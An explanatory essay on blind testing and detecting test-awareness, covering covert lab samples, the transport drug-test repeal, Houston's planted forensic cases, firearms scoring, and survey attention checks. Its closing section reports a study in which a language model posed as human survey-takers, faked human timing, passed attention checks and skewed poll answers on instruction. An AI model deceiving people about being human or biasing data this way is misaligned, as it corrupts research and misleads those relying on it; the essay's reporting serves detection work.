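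Open and blind results can also differ because the samples differ. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly and colleagues, 1999) examined how well laboratories in New York State's testing programme identified fungi. It compared the open results of 188 laboratories from 1982 to 1994 with results from a covert programme, in which 88 of those laboratories had identified the same species from patients' specimens during routine work.

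Error rates for *Candida albicans*, a common yeast, were similar in both programmes. For two of its relatives, *Candida tropicalis* and *Candida glabrata*, and for other common disease-causing fungi, laboratories made significantly more errors in the covert programme.

Reilly and colleagues write that the open format and the penalties for failure encourage staff to take extra precautions. But they also suggest that the open samples were easier, because the programme used ideal examples of each fungus, grown in the best conditions, and a fungus from a patient may not look like the one in the textbook. Unlike the blood lead study, this one did not send the same material by both routes, so its results don't show how much of the gap came from effort and how much from easier samples.

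The open results were still consistent enough for the researchers to accurately predict error rates on later open samples. Failing an open test is much stronger evidence about a laboratory's routine work than passing one, because a laboratory that cannot identify a perfect specimen under ideal conditions is unlikely to do better with a poor one on a busy day.

### Disguising a sample

Most programmes do not use blind samples, partly because of the work involved. W. Lee Hearn, a chemist at a testing company, told the Los Angeles Times that for a urine test, the auditor has to obtain controlled drugs and good urine, and then verify what the samples contain. When the newspaper contacted 35 companies in 1986, only two were sending blind samples to their laboratories, although most experts considered this the best check.

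Sometimes the auditor also needs someone to pose convincingly as a patient. *Novel methodology to assess sputum smear microscopy quality in private laboratories* describes a study in Karachi, Pakistan, in which three actors took spiked sputum to seven busy private laboratories. The actors gave false names and ages, carried prescriptions from a general practitioner and paid like any other customer. They were told never to open the containers, and they carried mobile phones in case something went wrong. Each laboratory received seven specimens, for a total of 49.

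Planting samples can be easier when a laboratory does it in its own workload, because its managers already control the paperwork. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a crime laboratory in Houston that does this. For drug tests, the US government instead required the laboratories' customers to send the blind samples.

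### The transport quota and its repeal

US law requires drug tests for transport workers in jobs that affect safety, such as airline pilots and truck drivers. Until 2018, their employers also had to send the testing laboratories blind samples, which arrived unannounced, under fictitious names and in the same packaging as real specimens. Only the sender knew whether the urine contained a drug or had been tampered with.

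The Department of Transportation's proposal *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (January 2017) reports that, starting in 1990, employers had to send three blind samples for every 100 employee specimens. For employers with at least 2,000 covered employees, about 80% of the blind samples had to be negative, and the rest had to cover all the drugs in the test about equally often. In 2001 the Department cut the rate to one per 100, with a maximum of 50 blind samples a quarter.

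An employer that tested 4,000 people a year would have sent 120 blind samples under the first rule. With 80% of them negative, 24 would have contained drugs, or about five for each of the five drug classes. At 1%, the employer would have sent 40 blind samples, and with the same mix only eight would have contained drugs, fewer than two for each class.

The proposal called for ending the duty. The Department had found no laboratory problems involving false positives since its 2000 rule introduced the lower rate. Every discrepancy it knew of was the fault of the company that made the blind sample. It also pointed to other safeguards. Inspectors visit the laboratories twice a year, the laboratories receive performance samples every quarter, and an employee who disputes a result can ask a second laboratory to test another bottle of the same urine. The Department estimated that repeal would save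 at least $3.1 million a year. With about 6.3 million tests a year, that is roughly 49 cents a test.

Fifteen of the 25 comments supported the idea and ten opposed it. The Department adopted it, and the duty ended on 1 January 2018.

In November 2017, the Department of Transportation's final rule, under the same title, said that blind samples had not revealed a single false positive in more than 25 years. It attributed this statement to the January proposal, but the proposal had made the specific claim only for the period since the 2000 rule. The longer record may well have been free of false positives too. For either period, how much their absence proves depends on how many blind samples were tested.

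### What a record without false positives leaves out

In a drug test, the known-bad item is a urine sample known to contain a drug, and the laboratory "rejects" it by reporting a positive result. A false positive is therefore a false rejection, and a false negative is a miss. The Department had evidence about the false rejection rate but presented none about the catch rate.

A laboratory that reported "negative" for every specimen, like a grader that passes everything, would have matched this record. The Los Angeles Times describes a laboratory that reported nearly all of a client's samples as negative. Peter Greaney, who part-owned a drug-testing consultancy, expected at least 5% of the samples to be positive but noticed that the laboratory was reporting only about 0.2%. When Greaney telephoned, the staff could not answer technical questions or tell illegal drugs from over-the-counter ones.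 The client switched to another laboratory, but the first one stayed in business.

Some opponents of the repeal objected that the Department had given no information about false negatives, which they said could damage a safety programme as much as false positives. The Department replied that the concern was speculative because none of the laboratories or makers of blind samples that had commented had supplied data to support it. It added that any false negatives might be caused by badly made blind samples, or by employers who ignored the instructions or the expiry date.

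A missed drug on a blind sample may be the sender's fault, which is a reason to investigate each case. The Department had little basis for complaining about missing data, because it had run the programme for more than 25 years. Employers had been sending samples that contained drugs, and somebody knew how many came back negative. According to the final rule, employers had to report false positives on blind samples to the Department, but the rule gives no count of missed drugs.

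The other safeguards are also better at finding false positives than false negatives. An employee who is sure that a positive result is wrong will ask for the second bottle to be tested, but someone who has taken drugs and tested negative will not. Inspections and quarterly performance samples can reveal missed drugs, but the earlier studies suggest that a laboratory may handle the samples with unusual care if it can recognise them as tests.

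The Department's account of the 2001 reduction has a similar weakness. The Department said that the cut from 3% to 1% had produced no known ill effects, but the cut removed two thirds of the samples that might have revealed any, at least for employers below the cap.

None of this shows that the laboratories were missing drugs in 2017. The studies that found many misses tested laboratories in the 1980s, and the certified laboratories of 2017 were under much closer supervision. The Department also reasonably worried most about false positives, which can end an innocent person's career. Its evidence supported the conclusion that employees had little to fear from laboratory error, but not the broader conclusion that there was no cause for concern about accuracy, because passengers also rely on a pilot's test to detect any drugs the pilot has taken.

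The same rule also added four opioids to the test, at an estimated cost of about $3.8 million a year, and the saving on blind samples would offset roughly four fifths of that. Some commenters pointed out that blind samples would be particularly useful while laboratories were starting to test for new drugs. This concern is somewhat weaker because many of the laboratories already tested for these opioids under private contracts.

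Opponents also argued that blind samples keep laboratories careful, much as random drug tests deter employees. The Department thought laboratories were unlikely to relax their standards over a small number of samples, because they faced federal inspections and needed a reputation for reliability to stay in business. Parsons and colleagues had suggested that occasional blind samples might discourage laboratories from giving open ones special treatment. Neither side had measured deterrence directly. Somebody could have done so by continuing to send blind samples to a few laboratories after the repeal and comparing the results with those from before it.

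### Blind samples from federal agencies

The US government also tests some of its own employees for drugs, and it has kept blind samples in that program. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023), which took effect on 1 February 2024, require each federal agency to send blind samples equal to at least 3% of its expected specimens for the year, up to a maximum of 400. About 75% must be negative and 15% must contain drugs. The other 10% must be urine that the sender has adulterated or replaced with something else, as an employee might do to beat the test.

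An agency that expects 4,000 specimens will therefore send 120 blind samples, of which about 90 will be negative, 18 will contain drugs and 12 will imitate cheating. The large share of negatives partly serves to disguise the blind samples. If most of them contained drugs, a laboratory whose real specimens are nearly all negative would have reason to suspect that any positive was planted. However, the negative samples can reveal only false positives or false accusations of tampering.

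The guidelines also control how hard the positive samples are to detect. A laboratory's initial test counts a drug as present only above a cutoff concentration, and a positive blind sample must contain 1.5 to 2 times that amount. If the cutoff is 100 units, the sample must contain 150 to 200. This margin keeps the sample positive even if some of the drug breaks down in transit, but a laboratory whose machine misses everything below 140 units would still pass.

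Samples nearer the cutoff can come from inside the laboratory, where staff can control their condition. At facilities that do only initial drug tests, each batch must include a control 25% above the cutoff and another 25% below it. It must also include at least one control that looks to the analysts like a donor's specimen. Together with the samples that calibrate the machine, these controls must make up at least 10% of each batch.

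For the samples from outside, the collector invents initials for the label and tries to scatter the blind samples at random among real ones. The collector then marks the sample as blind only on the copy of the paperwork that goes to the medical review officer, the doctor who checks the laboratory's results before they reach the employer. The officer has to know because someone might otherwise look for an employee who does not exist.

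A wrong answer key could do serious damage here. Suppose a supplier's "drug-free" urine contains some cocaine. A laboratory that correctly detects it will appear to have reported a false positive. Under the guidelines, a false positive on an employee's test is an example of the poor performance that can lead the government to revoke a laboratory's certification. Everyone who had recently failed a test there might also have grounds to challenge the result.

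The guidelines therefore require a discrepancy to be treated as a possible error by the laboratory, the supplier or the collector. The supplier must test each blind sample before sending it out. If the laboratory's result still doesn't match, the medical review officer asks the laboratory whether it made an error, then asks the supplier and the collector the same question. If there is no obvious explanation, the case goes to the Health Department, which must investigate. The same procedure explicitly covers cases in which a laboratory reports "negative" for a sample that should be positive. The collector must also submit each blind sample in two bottles, as with a real specimen, which should leave some urine for another laboratory to test if the first laboratory and the supplier disagree.

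The Health Department estimates that federal agencies test about 275,000 urine specimens a year under this system, compared with 6.3 million tests a year in the transport programme. So the duty to send blind samples now applies to only about 4% of the two programmes' combined specimens.

These figures do, however, suggest a better argument for the transport repeal than the absence of false positives. Both programmes use laboratories certified by the Health Department, so the agencies' blind samples may check many of the same machines and staff. If every agency sent 3% and none reached the cap, there would be about 8,250 blind samples a year, about 1,240 of them containing drugs. Transport workers' tests benefit only if laboratories treat specimens from both programmes alike. If staff can tell from the paperwork which programme a specimen belongs to, they will know that one from a trucking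 company is almost certainly real, and that nobody is likely to find out if they miss something in it.

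## The Houston crime laboratory: planted cases and how analysts spotted them

The Houston Forensic Science Center tests evidence for the city's police, including drugs, guns, fingerprints and drivers' blood. Since 2015 it has planted false cases among the real ones. It gives analysts a small reward for spotting them, so it has an unusually detailed record of which features reveal a planted case.

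### Building a false case

The laboratory's quality division prepares the cases. It reports to the executives and is separate from the sections it tests. Hundl and colleagues describe how its staff build a drink-driving case. The staff invent a suspect, with a name and date of birth from a fake-name website, an address from an online map and a made-up driving licence number. They give the case a real number from the police records system, created close to the date of the supposed offence. They buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's labels, seal the tubes in the kit that police officers use and add an officer's initials. They take the kit to the police property room, where it gets a barcode and joins the real evidence.

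Most other evidence needs a request from a police officer, whose name the analyst can see. Several officers let the division submit test requests in their names. Staff tell the officer about each one in case an analyst calls with a question, since an officer who had never heard of the case would reveal that it was a test.

Police databases are a harder problem. The local fingerprint database holds staff members' prints under five aliases. The planted crimes are always burglaries, car thefts and the like, because prints from violent crimes also go to state and federal databases, which hold the same prints under the staff's real names. To keep planted DNA out of CODIS, the national DNA database, analysts compare unknown profiles with an internal list of staff and purchased samples. The laboratory has still accidentally uploaded two planted profiles to CODIS. The Texas Forensic Science Commission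 (2025) considered the incident but took no further action.

By 2018, the monthly target for planted cases in each section was 5% of the average number of cases it had completed per month the previous year. This came to 30 cases in drugs, 14 in toxicology and one in firearms. Blood cost about $29,000 in 2018, while materials for the other sections cost very little, partly because the police handed over drugs and guns they were about to destroy. Labour costs more than materials, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

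### Results from 2015 to 2018

The division submitted 973 cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018, and analysts completed 901 of them in that time. The laboratory judged all 901 satisfactory. Analysts recognised 51 as tests.

| Section | Completed | Recognised | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
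| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones, computers, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

The other 40 cases were firearms "blind verifications", in which a second examiner checks the evidence without seeing the first one's conclusions. Examiners knew when they were doing these, so they had no hidden test to recognise. Excluding these cases, analysts recognised 51 of 861, or 5.9%. Firearms has the highest rate in the table, but three cases are too few to show that firearms examiners are better at spotting tests than drug analysts.

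### What counted as satisfactory

The record of 901 satisfactory results out of 901 depends on a fairly generous definition of success. A blood result was satisfactory if the supplier's target fell within the laboratory's margin of uncertainty, about 9%. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) gives the readings for 317 cases. Analysts found no alcohol in any of the 89 negative samples. For samples with a target of 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for drivers in Texas, every reading was between 0.073 and 0.078.

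Those readings passed, but the average was below the target at all five concentrations tested, which a simple count of passes would not have shown. Either the laboratory measured slightly low or the tubes contained slightly less alcohol than the supplier intended. If the laboratory measured low, the error favoured drivers.

Some satisfactory cases also revealed mistakes. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box asking for fingerprints from a drug package. They went ahead with the drug test, which voided the fingerprint request. The case still passed because the report on a drug case only had to name the expected substance. The laboratory then told its evidence technicians to look for ticked boxes too.

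Hundl and colleagues blame the samples' preparation for results that differed from the answer key. One analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample meant to contain only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated it. Another planted item, a cigarette dipped in the drug PCP, had too little PCP left to detect when the division submitted it a second time. A supervisor retested the cigarette, which makes that explanation more credible than the division's word alone would.

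The fingerprint results differ depending on whether the auditor is testing the examiners or the whole search, including the software. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021) covers 376 prints that the division planted over two years. Examiners made no false matches, but they found no match for 41% of the prints, although the right person was in the database. In almost all of these cases, the search software had failed to list that person as a candidate. When the software listed the right person, examiners missed the match only twice. Houston counts a search as satisfactory if the software didn't list the right person, which is fair to the examiner even though the detective still gets no name.

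### What gave the cases away

Analysts see hundreds of real cases and notice small differences. The division learned about many of them only because analysts reported them, and it then changed how it prepared the next cases:

| What analysts noticed | What the laboratory changed |
|---|---|
| The handwriting on forms was too neat for a police officer | Staff wrote messily or with the wrong hand |
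| The packaging differed from that of the police property room | Staff studied how the police package evidence |
| Several blood kits in one batch had consecutive case numbers | Staff spread deliveries over more days |
| Two analysts working close together got almost identical readings from the same drug | Supervisors gave planted cases to analysts who sat apart |
| Purchased drugs did not look like Houston street drugs | The police supplied seized drugs due for destruction |
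| A gun came from the laboratory's own reference collection | The police supplied guns due for destruction |

Some of these cases would have been convincing on their own. Analysts spotted the fake blood kits only because the kits arrived together, and the fake drug sample only because two colleagues compared their results. An auditor who checks each fake individually will miss this kind of clue.

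Other clues came from how staff had made or handled the evidence. One firearms examiner thought some fired evidence looked "too clean". A fingerprint analyst found prints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would touch in normal use. In another case, the chain of custody, the record of everyone who had held the item, listed the quality division.

One examiner correctly identified a case as a test, saying that the gun "smelled familiar", but she had never examined that gun before, so at least one of the 51 correct identifications was partly luck.

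A drawback of the repairs is that more people may need to know which cases are false. Supervisors must know about planted drug cases to keep them apart. Fingerprint managers usually know too, so that they can avoid giving one examiner the same alias twice, although the division sometimes doesn't tell them, to make the test more realistic.

Hundl and colleagues write that they had to imitate so many common packaging and labelling mistakes in the planted cases that police must be making them far too often.

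It is hard to say how much each repair helped, because Hundl and colleagues give recognition totals for the whole period rather than for each year. They do say that analysts often noticed similar drug cases at the start.

### Paying analysts to report a test

An analyst who spots a planted case could take extra care with it and say nothing. The result would then look like evidence about routine work when it wasn't. To discourage this, the laboratory gives a $10 Starbucks gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a planted case and charges $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts must also explain what made them suspicious, so the division knows what to fix.

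If an analyst thinks the probability that a case is planted is *p*, and values the card at its full $10, calling it is worthwhile when:

10 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%, so an analyst who is 90% sure that a case is real should still call it a test.

Calling every case would lose money. If the division plants one case for every 20 real ones, an analyst who calls all 21 will win a $10 card and pay $20 in penalties. But even a weak clue can change this. If neat handwriting is twice as common on planted forms as on real ones, there will be one planted case for every ten real ones among the neatly written forms. An analyst who called only those would break even, and any stronger clue would make a call profitable.

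This design makes sense for an auditor who wants to hear about weak suspicions, since a false alarm costs little. An auditor who wanted only confident reports could raise the penalty to $10, so that analysts would need to be more than 50% sure.

In practice, analysts seem to have been much more cautious than the reward required. In roughly the first four years, the laboratory's director, Peter Stout, paid out about a dozen cards and collected a couple of dollars. If analysts had called every case they thought had a 10% chance of being planted, there would probably have been many more wrong guesses. They may have kept weaker suspicions to themselves, in which case 51 understates how often they suspected a test. (A dozen cards is also far fewer than 51, perhaps because one report could cover several cases.)

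A drawback of the reward is that it made analysts what Hundl and colleagues call hyperaware of the programme, and analysts who hunt for tests will find more of them. But that awareness may also keep them careful, as opponents of the transport repeal argued about blind urine samples.

Like LIGO's honour system, the scheme depends on analysts wanting the programme to work, because a corrupt analyst would gain more by keeping a clue secret than by reporting it for a $10 card.

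### When the examiner says "inconclusive"

The evaluators described so far either pass or reject an item, but firearms examiners have a third option. They compare marks on bullets or ejected cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. They report an "identification" if they conclude that it did, an "elimination" if they conclude that it did not, and "inconclusive" if they cannot tell.

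*Blind testing in firearms* reports on 51 planted cases that Houston's examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Two examiners agreed on each conclusion. The quality division or the firearms manager often marked items with ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so that they could later tell which gun had fired what. The examiners made no wrong identifications or eliminations, but often gave no definite answer:

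| Comparison | Number | Correct | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 194 | 184 (95%) | 10 (5%) |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 71 | 24 (34%) | 47 (66%) |
| Bullets, same gun | 192 | 83 (43%) | 109 (57%) |
| Bullets, different guns | 72 | 13 (18%) | 59 (82%) |

Overall, examiners were inconclusive on 31% of true identifications and 74% of true eliminations. The study's combined rate is 40.3%, but its total includes 29 items that were unfit for comparison. Among the 529 comparisons with a definite true answer, the rate was 42.5%.

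The laboratory counts all of these inconclusive results as satisfactory if the conclusion was technically sound. It argues mainly that some evidence does not contain the answer. A bullet may be badly damaged, and some guns, such as Glocks, leave poor marks on bullets. Houston deliberately included difficult items to find the limits of the method. The laboratory compares an inconclusive result to a drug level too low for a machine to detect, and warns that forcing examiners to choose could lead to errors. In one case, an examiner was ready to conclude, correctly, that two bullets came from the same gun, but agreed with a colleague to call the result inconclusive because the bullets were distorted. The firearms manager looked at the bullets and agreed.

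The objection to Houston's scoring is that it counts both a correct answer and a sound abstention as satisfactory, so an examiner who always answers "inconclusive" would have a perfect record and be useless. An examiner with any doubt gains nothing in the score by answering, but risks an error. These examiners mostly thought the cases were real, so they were probably not abstaining to pass a test. But the laboratory can report zero errors no matter how often they abstain.

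Poor evidence doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Examiners identified 95% of the cartridge cases that came from the same gun, so the marks were usually clear enough to use. Yet they eliminated only 34% of those from different guns. According to the study, eliminations need stronger proof because different ammunition or changes to a gun can make its marks look different. That may be good practice, but it means a suspect whose gun was not involved will often get "inconclusive" instead of a result that helps clear them.

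*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar imbalance among 228 examiners from laboratories across the United States, who made 1,811 comparisons. Examiners answered "inconclusive" on 59 of 911 pairs from the same gun (6%) and 323 of 900 pairs from different guns (36%). An inconclusive answer is therefore evidence that the guns were different, even though it sounds neutral. Guyll and colleagues argue that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence. They also found that some examiners often answered "inconclusive" on pairs from different guns while others rarely or never did, which suggests that personal habit matters as well as the quality of the evidence.

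The error rate for Houston's 529 comparisons depends on how the auditor scores abstentions. It is 0% if abstentions are acceptable or left out. It rises to 22.5% if they count as eliminations, because both fail to link the gun to the crime, and to 42.5% if they all count as errors.

One solution is to decide beforehand which items a competent examiner should be able to resolve. Houston's firearms manager usually had an idea of which ones these were, but the laboratory did not consistently write it down. Guyll and colleagues point out that a panel of experts could be wrong, and might mark an examiner down for a true conclusion. For fingerprints, software can rate the clarity of a print before anyone examines it. In the CSAFE study, prints with good ratings were more than twice as likely to lead to correct conclusions as those with the worst ratings.

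Another solution is to give one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and minus *c* for an error. An examiner can then expect to gain by answering only if their confidence is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 90% if an error loses nine points. Choosing *c* makes the auditor state how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Whichever scoring rule is used, the auditor should publish the shares of correct, wrong and inconclusive answers separately for matches and non-matches, so that readers can apply their own rule.

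The Houston Forensic Science Center's *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) now requires reports to give the reason for an inconclusive result. This should make it easier to check whether that result was justified.

However, new firearms results are arriving very slowly. Charts in Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), the papers for January, show that the division planted more than 300 cases across the laboratory in 2025. Twelve of these were for firearms, but examiners apparently completed only one that year. They completed one more in March 2026 and none in April, according to the center's May papers. The likely reason is the growing backlog of firearms work described in the center's January minutes, since planted cases wait in the same queue as real ones.

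## Surveys and crowd work: attention checks and gold questions

In a hearing test, listeners press a button when they hear a faint tone. Some press on a guess, so experimenters include catch trials, in which they play no tone. Anyone who presses during a catch trial must be guessing or mistaken.

Catch trials also help the experimenter estimate how much guessing has inflated a score. Suppose a listener reports hearing 80% of the tones but also presses on 20% of the catch trials. On the simplest model, the listener truly hears some share *h* of the tones and guesses on the rest, pressing as often as in silence:

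0.80 = *h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.20

This gives *h* = 75%. A second listener who also reports 80% of the tones, but presses on 60% of the catch trials, has truly heard only 50%. The model is crude, because people can half-hear a tone and because how readily they press also depends on how many trials are silent. But without catch trials, the two listeners would have the same score.

Survey researchers have a similar problem, because a person who clicks through a questionnaire without reading it still produces a complete set of answers. To find these people, researchers add attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them should answer in a particular way.

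### Questions with only one sensible answer

The simplest attention check is an instructed response, such as "Select 'disagree' for this statement". Kung and colleagues (2018) write in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?* that these items have been very successful at screening out careless respondents.

Other checks ask about impossible or extremely unlikely claims. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 US adults who had signed up to take surveys online. It asked whether they used Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew had made up, and whether they had been paid in 2023 by the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. It also asked whether they had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes) or served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two were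 ever built. At least one of the four questions got a "yes" from 18% of respondents. These questions would not catch someone who answered "no" to everything without reading.

A third type hides an instruction in a block of text. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, showed people what looked like a question about which sports they play. The text above it told them to ignore the list of sports and click on the title instead. In the paper version, they had to write "I read the instructions" somewhere on the page. Many people didn't:

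| Participants | Number | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| On paper, students considering a psychology degree | 336 | 17.5% |
| On paper, students not considering one | 87 | 28.7% |
| On paper, students not considering one, supervised | 57 | 14.0% |
| On a computer, first study | 213 | 46% |
| On a computer, second study | 144 | 35% |

Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated a classic experiment to find out whether failing the attention check mattered. Participants imagined sitting on a hot beach while a companion offered to fetch a cold soda, and stated the most they would pay for it. Half read that the soda came from a fancy resort and half that it came from a run-down grocery store. In earlier research, people were willing to pay more for soda from the resort.

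In the first study, the full sample showed no such effect. Participants who passed the check gave average prices of $3.04 for the resort and $2.05 for the store. Those who failed gave widely scattered prices, with no significant difference between the resort and the store. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference in effect between the two groups was not statistically significant.

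In the second study, participants took the check first, and anyone who failed had to repeat it until they passed. Of the 50 who failed, 35 passed on the second attempt and all had passed by the fifth. They could follow the instruction once they read it, so they had mostly lacked effort rather than skill. They then answered the soda question much like everyone else, offering $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store.

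Asking people whether they are trying is a poor substitute for an attention check. In the first study, participants who failed the check reported almost exactly the same motivation as those who passed, but they finished in an average of 153 seconds, compared with 191 for those who passed.

### Checks that change the answers

A check can also affect people who would have passed anyway. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, suspected that a hidden instruction teaches people to look for tricks in later questions. They ran two online experiments in which some participants took the check before a reasoning task and others after it.

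The reasoning tasks had tempting wrong answers. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants who had already taken the check did better on the tasks, which suggests that the check made them think more carefully. In a University of Michigan news release, *Online survey researchers should be cautious with trick questions* (2015), Hauser warns that such questions may produce results that would not occur in everyday thinking.

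Later studies suggest that this effect has limits. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks Does Not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser and colleagues, 2016) found that a check did not weaken several familiar effects of survey wording and layout on people's answers. Kung and colleagues found no evidence that checks distorted answers to standard questionnaires. Neither result contradicts the 2015 experiments, which used different tasks. A trick question may put people on guard only against later questions that also look like tricks.

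An obvious check may make people work more carefully for the rest of the session. A survey researcher may be glad of this, but it should worry an auditor who wants to know how carefully people usually work.

### Who is left after the careless leave

Researchers often drop everyone who fails a check, which can change the makeup of the sample. Suppose 600 older people and 400 younger people take a survey, and 10% of the older and 40% of the younger fail. Dropping those who fail leaves 540 older people and 240 younger ones, so the younger share falls from 40% to 31%. The researcher can give the remaining younger people more weight, but this assumes that the younger people who passed think like those who failed.

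Oppenheimer and colleagues found no difference by age or gender in how often people failed the attention check, but they tested participants from a single university and warned that a more diverse sample might differ. They preferred to make participants who failed try the check again, as in their second study, because this keeps everyone in the sample.

In an experiment, the timing of the attention check also matters. If participants read one of two stories before the check, more readers of the duller story may fail it, and dropping them would make the two groups no longer comparable. Putting the check first avoids this problem but may change how people read the stories.

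In the Pew survey, the impossible claims flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic White people. The more likely explanation is that insincere respondents falsely claim to belong to certain groups, perhaps to qualify for surveys aimed at them, and Mercer doesn't conclude that Hispanic people are careless. If the flagged respondents are misreporting their ethnicity, dropping them makes the sample more accurate, even though it appears to remove a minority.

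Dropping the people these questions flagged reduced the share of nonsensical or otherwise poor written answers from 12% to 7%. The share of people who said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other questions also fell, from 7% to 1%, but that result is partly circular because the check had flagged people for saying "yes".

Another screen made matters worse. Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses and looked for them in a national voter file. Keeping only the matches removed 64% of the sample and raised the share who said "yes" to at least 10 questions from 7% to 12%. About half of all respondents had declined to give their details, so the screen removed many people because they valued their privacy. Those who declined seem to have been more honest, since only 3% of them said "yes" that often, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

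### Gold questions and workers who compare notes

Attention checks test whether people read a question. Customers who pay people to label data, for example to mark which photographs contain a bicycle, also need to know whether the labels are right. Many therefore mix in questions with known answers, called gold questions.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers can identify gold questions by pooling what they see. This works because gold questions are expensive to prepare, so customers keep a limited stock and show the same ones to many workers.

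Suppose 100 workers label 10,000 photographs, with three workers labelling each one. If one task in ten is a gold question, gold questions will come up about 3,300 times. With a stock of 50, each will appear about 67 times. If ten of the workers share records, they will see each gold question about seven times on average, but no ordinary photograph more than three times, so any photograph they see more often than that must be a gold question. A worker acting alone couldn't detect this, because each worker sees a given photograph only once.

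Checco and colleagues built a browser plug-in and a shared server to identify gold questions automatically, and tested the system with data from a real labelling platform. It still worked when the customer randomised the gold questions in various ways or generated them by program. Workers who used the system spent more time on the gold questions it identified but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. The customer gets better labels, but the gold questions become a less trustworthy measure of ordinary work, as with the blood lead laboratories that recognised their test samples.

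The defence is a large stock of fresh gold questions. In the example, the customer would need about 1,100 so that each appears only three times, as an ordinary photograph does. The customer would also have to replace them for the next job, and somebody must establish the right answer to each one.

Customers who mainly want good labels can instead show workers the gold questions openly. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports experiments with tasks like marking objects in images, where some images take much more work than others. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality better than doing only one, and adding warnings and bonuses improved it further. This is a way to manage workers rather than audit them, since workers who know which questions are tests can take more care on those than on the rest.

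### A synthetic respondent that reads everything

Attention checks work because careless people don't read the questions, but a language model reads all of them. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) tested a program that takes surveys while posing as a person. Westwood gave OpenAI's o4-mini model an invented age, education, income and home state, and about 500 words of instructions on answering as such a person would. The program also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed its answers one key at a time, with typos.

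Westwood gave an AI respondent 20 published attention checks 300 times each, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts. It never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* that even small, freely available models could pass the attention checks in a survey the researchers built.

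Westwood also tried tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly or writing code in FORTRAN. The program declined 97.7% of them. This result is less impressive than the one for attention checks, because Westwood had used tasks of this kind to refine the instructions, whereas the attention checks were new.

Instructions could also bias the program's answers. By default, it named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time. When Westwood told it never to answer negatively about China, this fell to 11.7%. An instruction to favour Republicans raised its support for the party's 2028 presidential candidate from 38.3% to 97.3%, but hardly changed which party it claimed to belong to. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls, averaging about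 1,600 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 election.

An attention check cannot detect this kind of bias, because the program reads and understands each question before giving the answer its instructions favour. Likewise, an evaluator that passes every attention check has shown that it reads the items, but it may still approve bad ones to please someone.

### How many respondents are machines?

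Showing that a program can pass a survey does not show that such programs are common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that following a link to one survey is much easier than surviving on a platform that tracks each account's history and devices. They also object that Westwood withheld the program's code, so nobody else can check the results. (One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it.)

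For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. Their detector flagged 11–16% of respondents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% from any other platform. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models.

The detector had itself passed a test with known answers. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), it caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. This is good evidence that it detects those five systems, but it might miss others. Prolific built the detector and funded the study, and Westwood objected that the company had not let outside researchers examine the detector. Each side has therefore withheld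 something the other would need to check its main claim.

Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, report much higher figures. On seven platforms, 6% to 41% of participants failed their tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, which may explain much of the disagreement. People may also take more care in person than at home, in which case some of those who failed online were careless humans.

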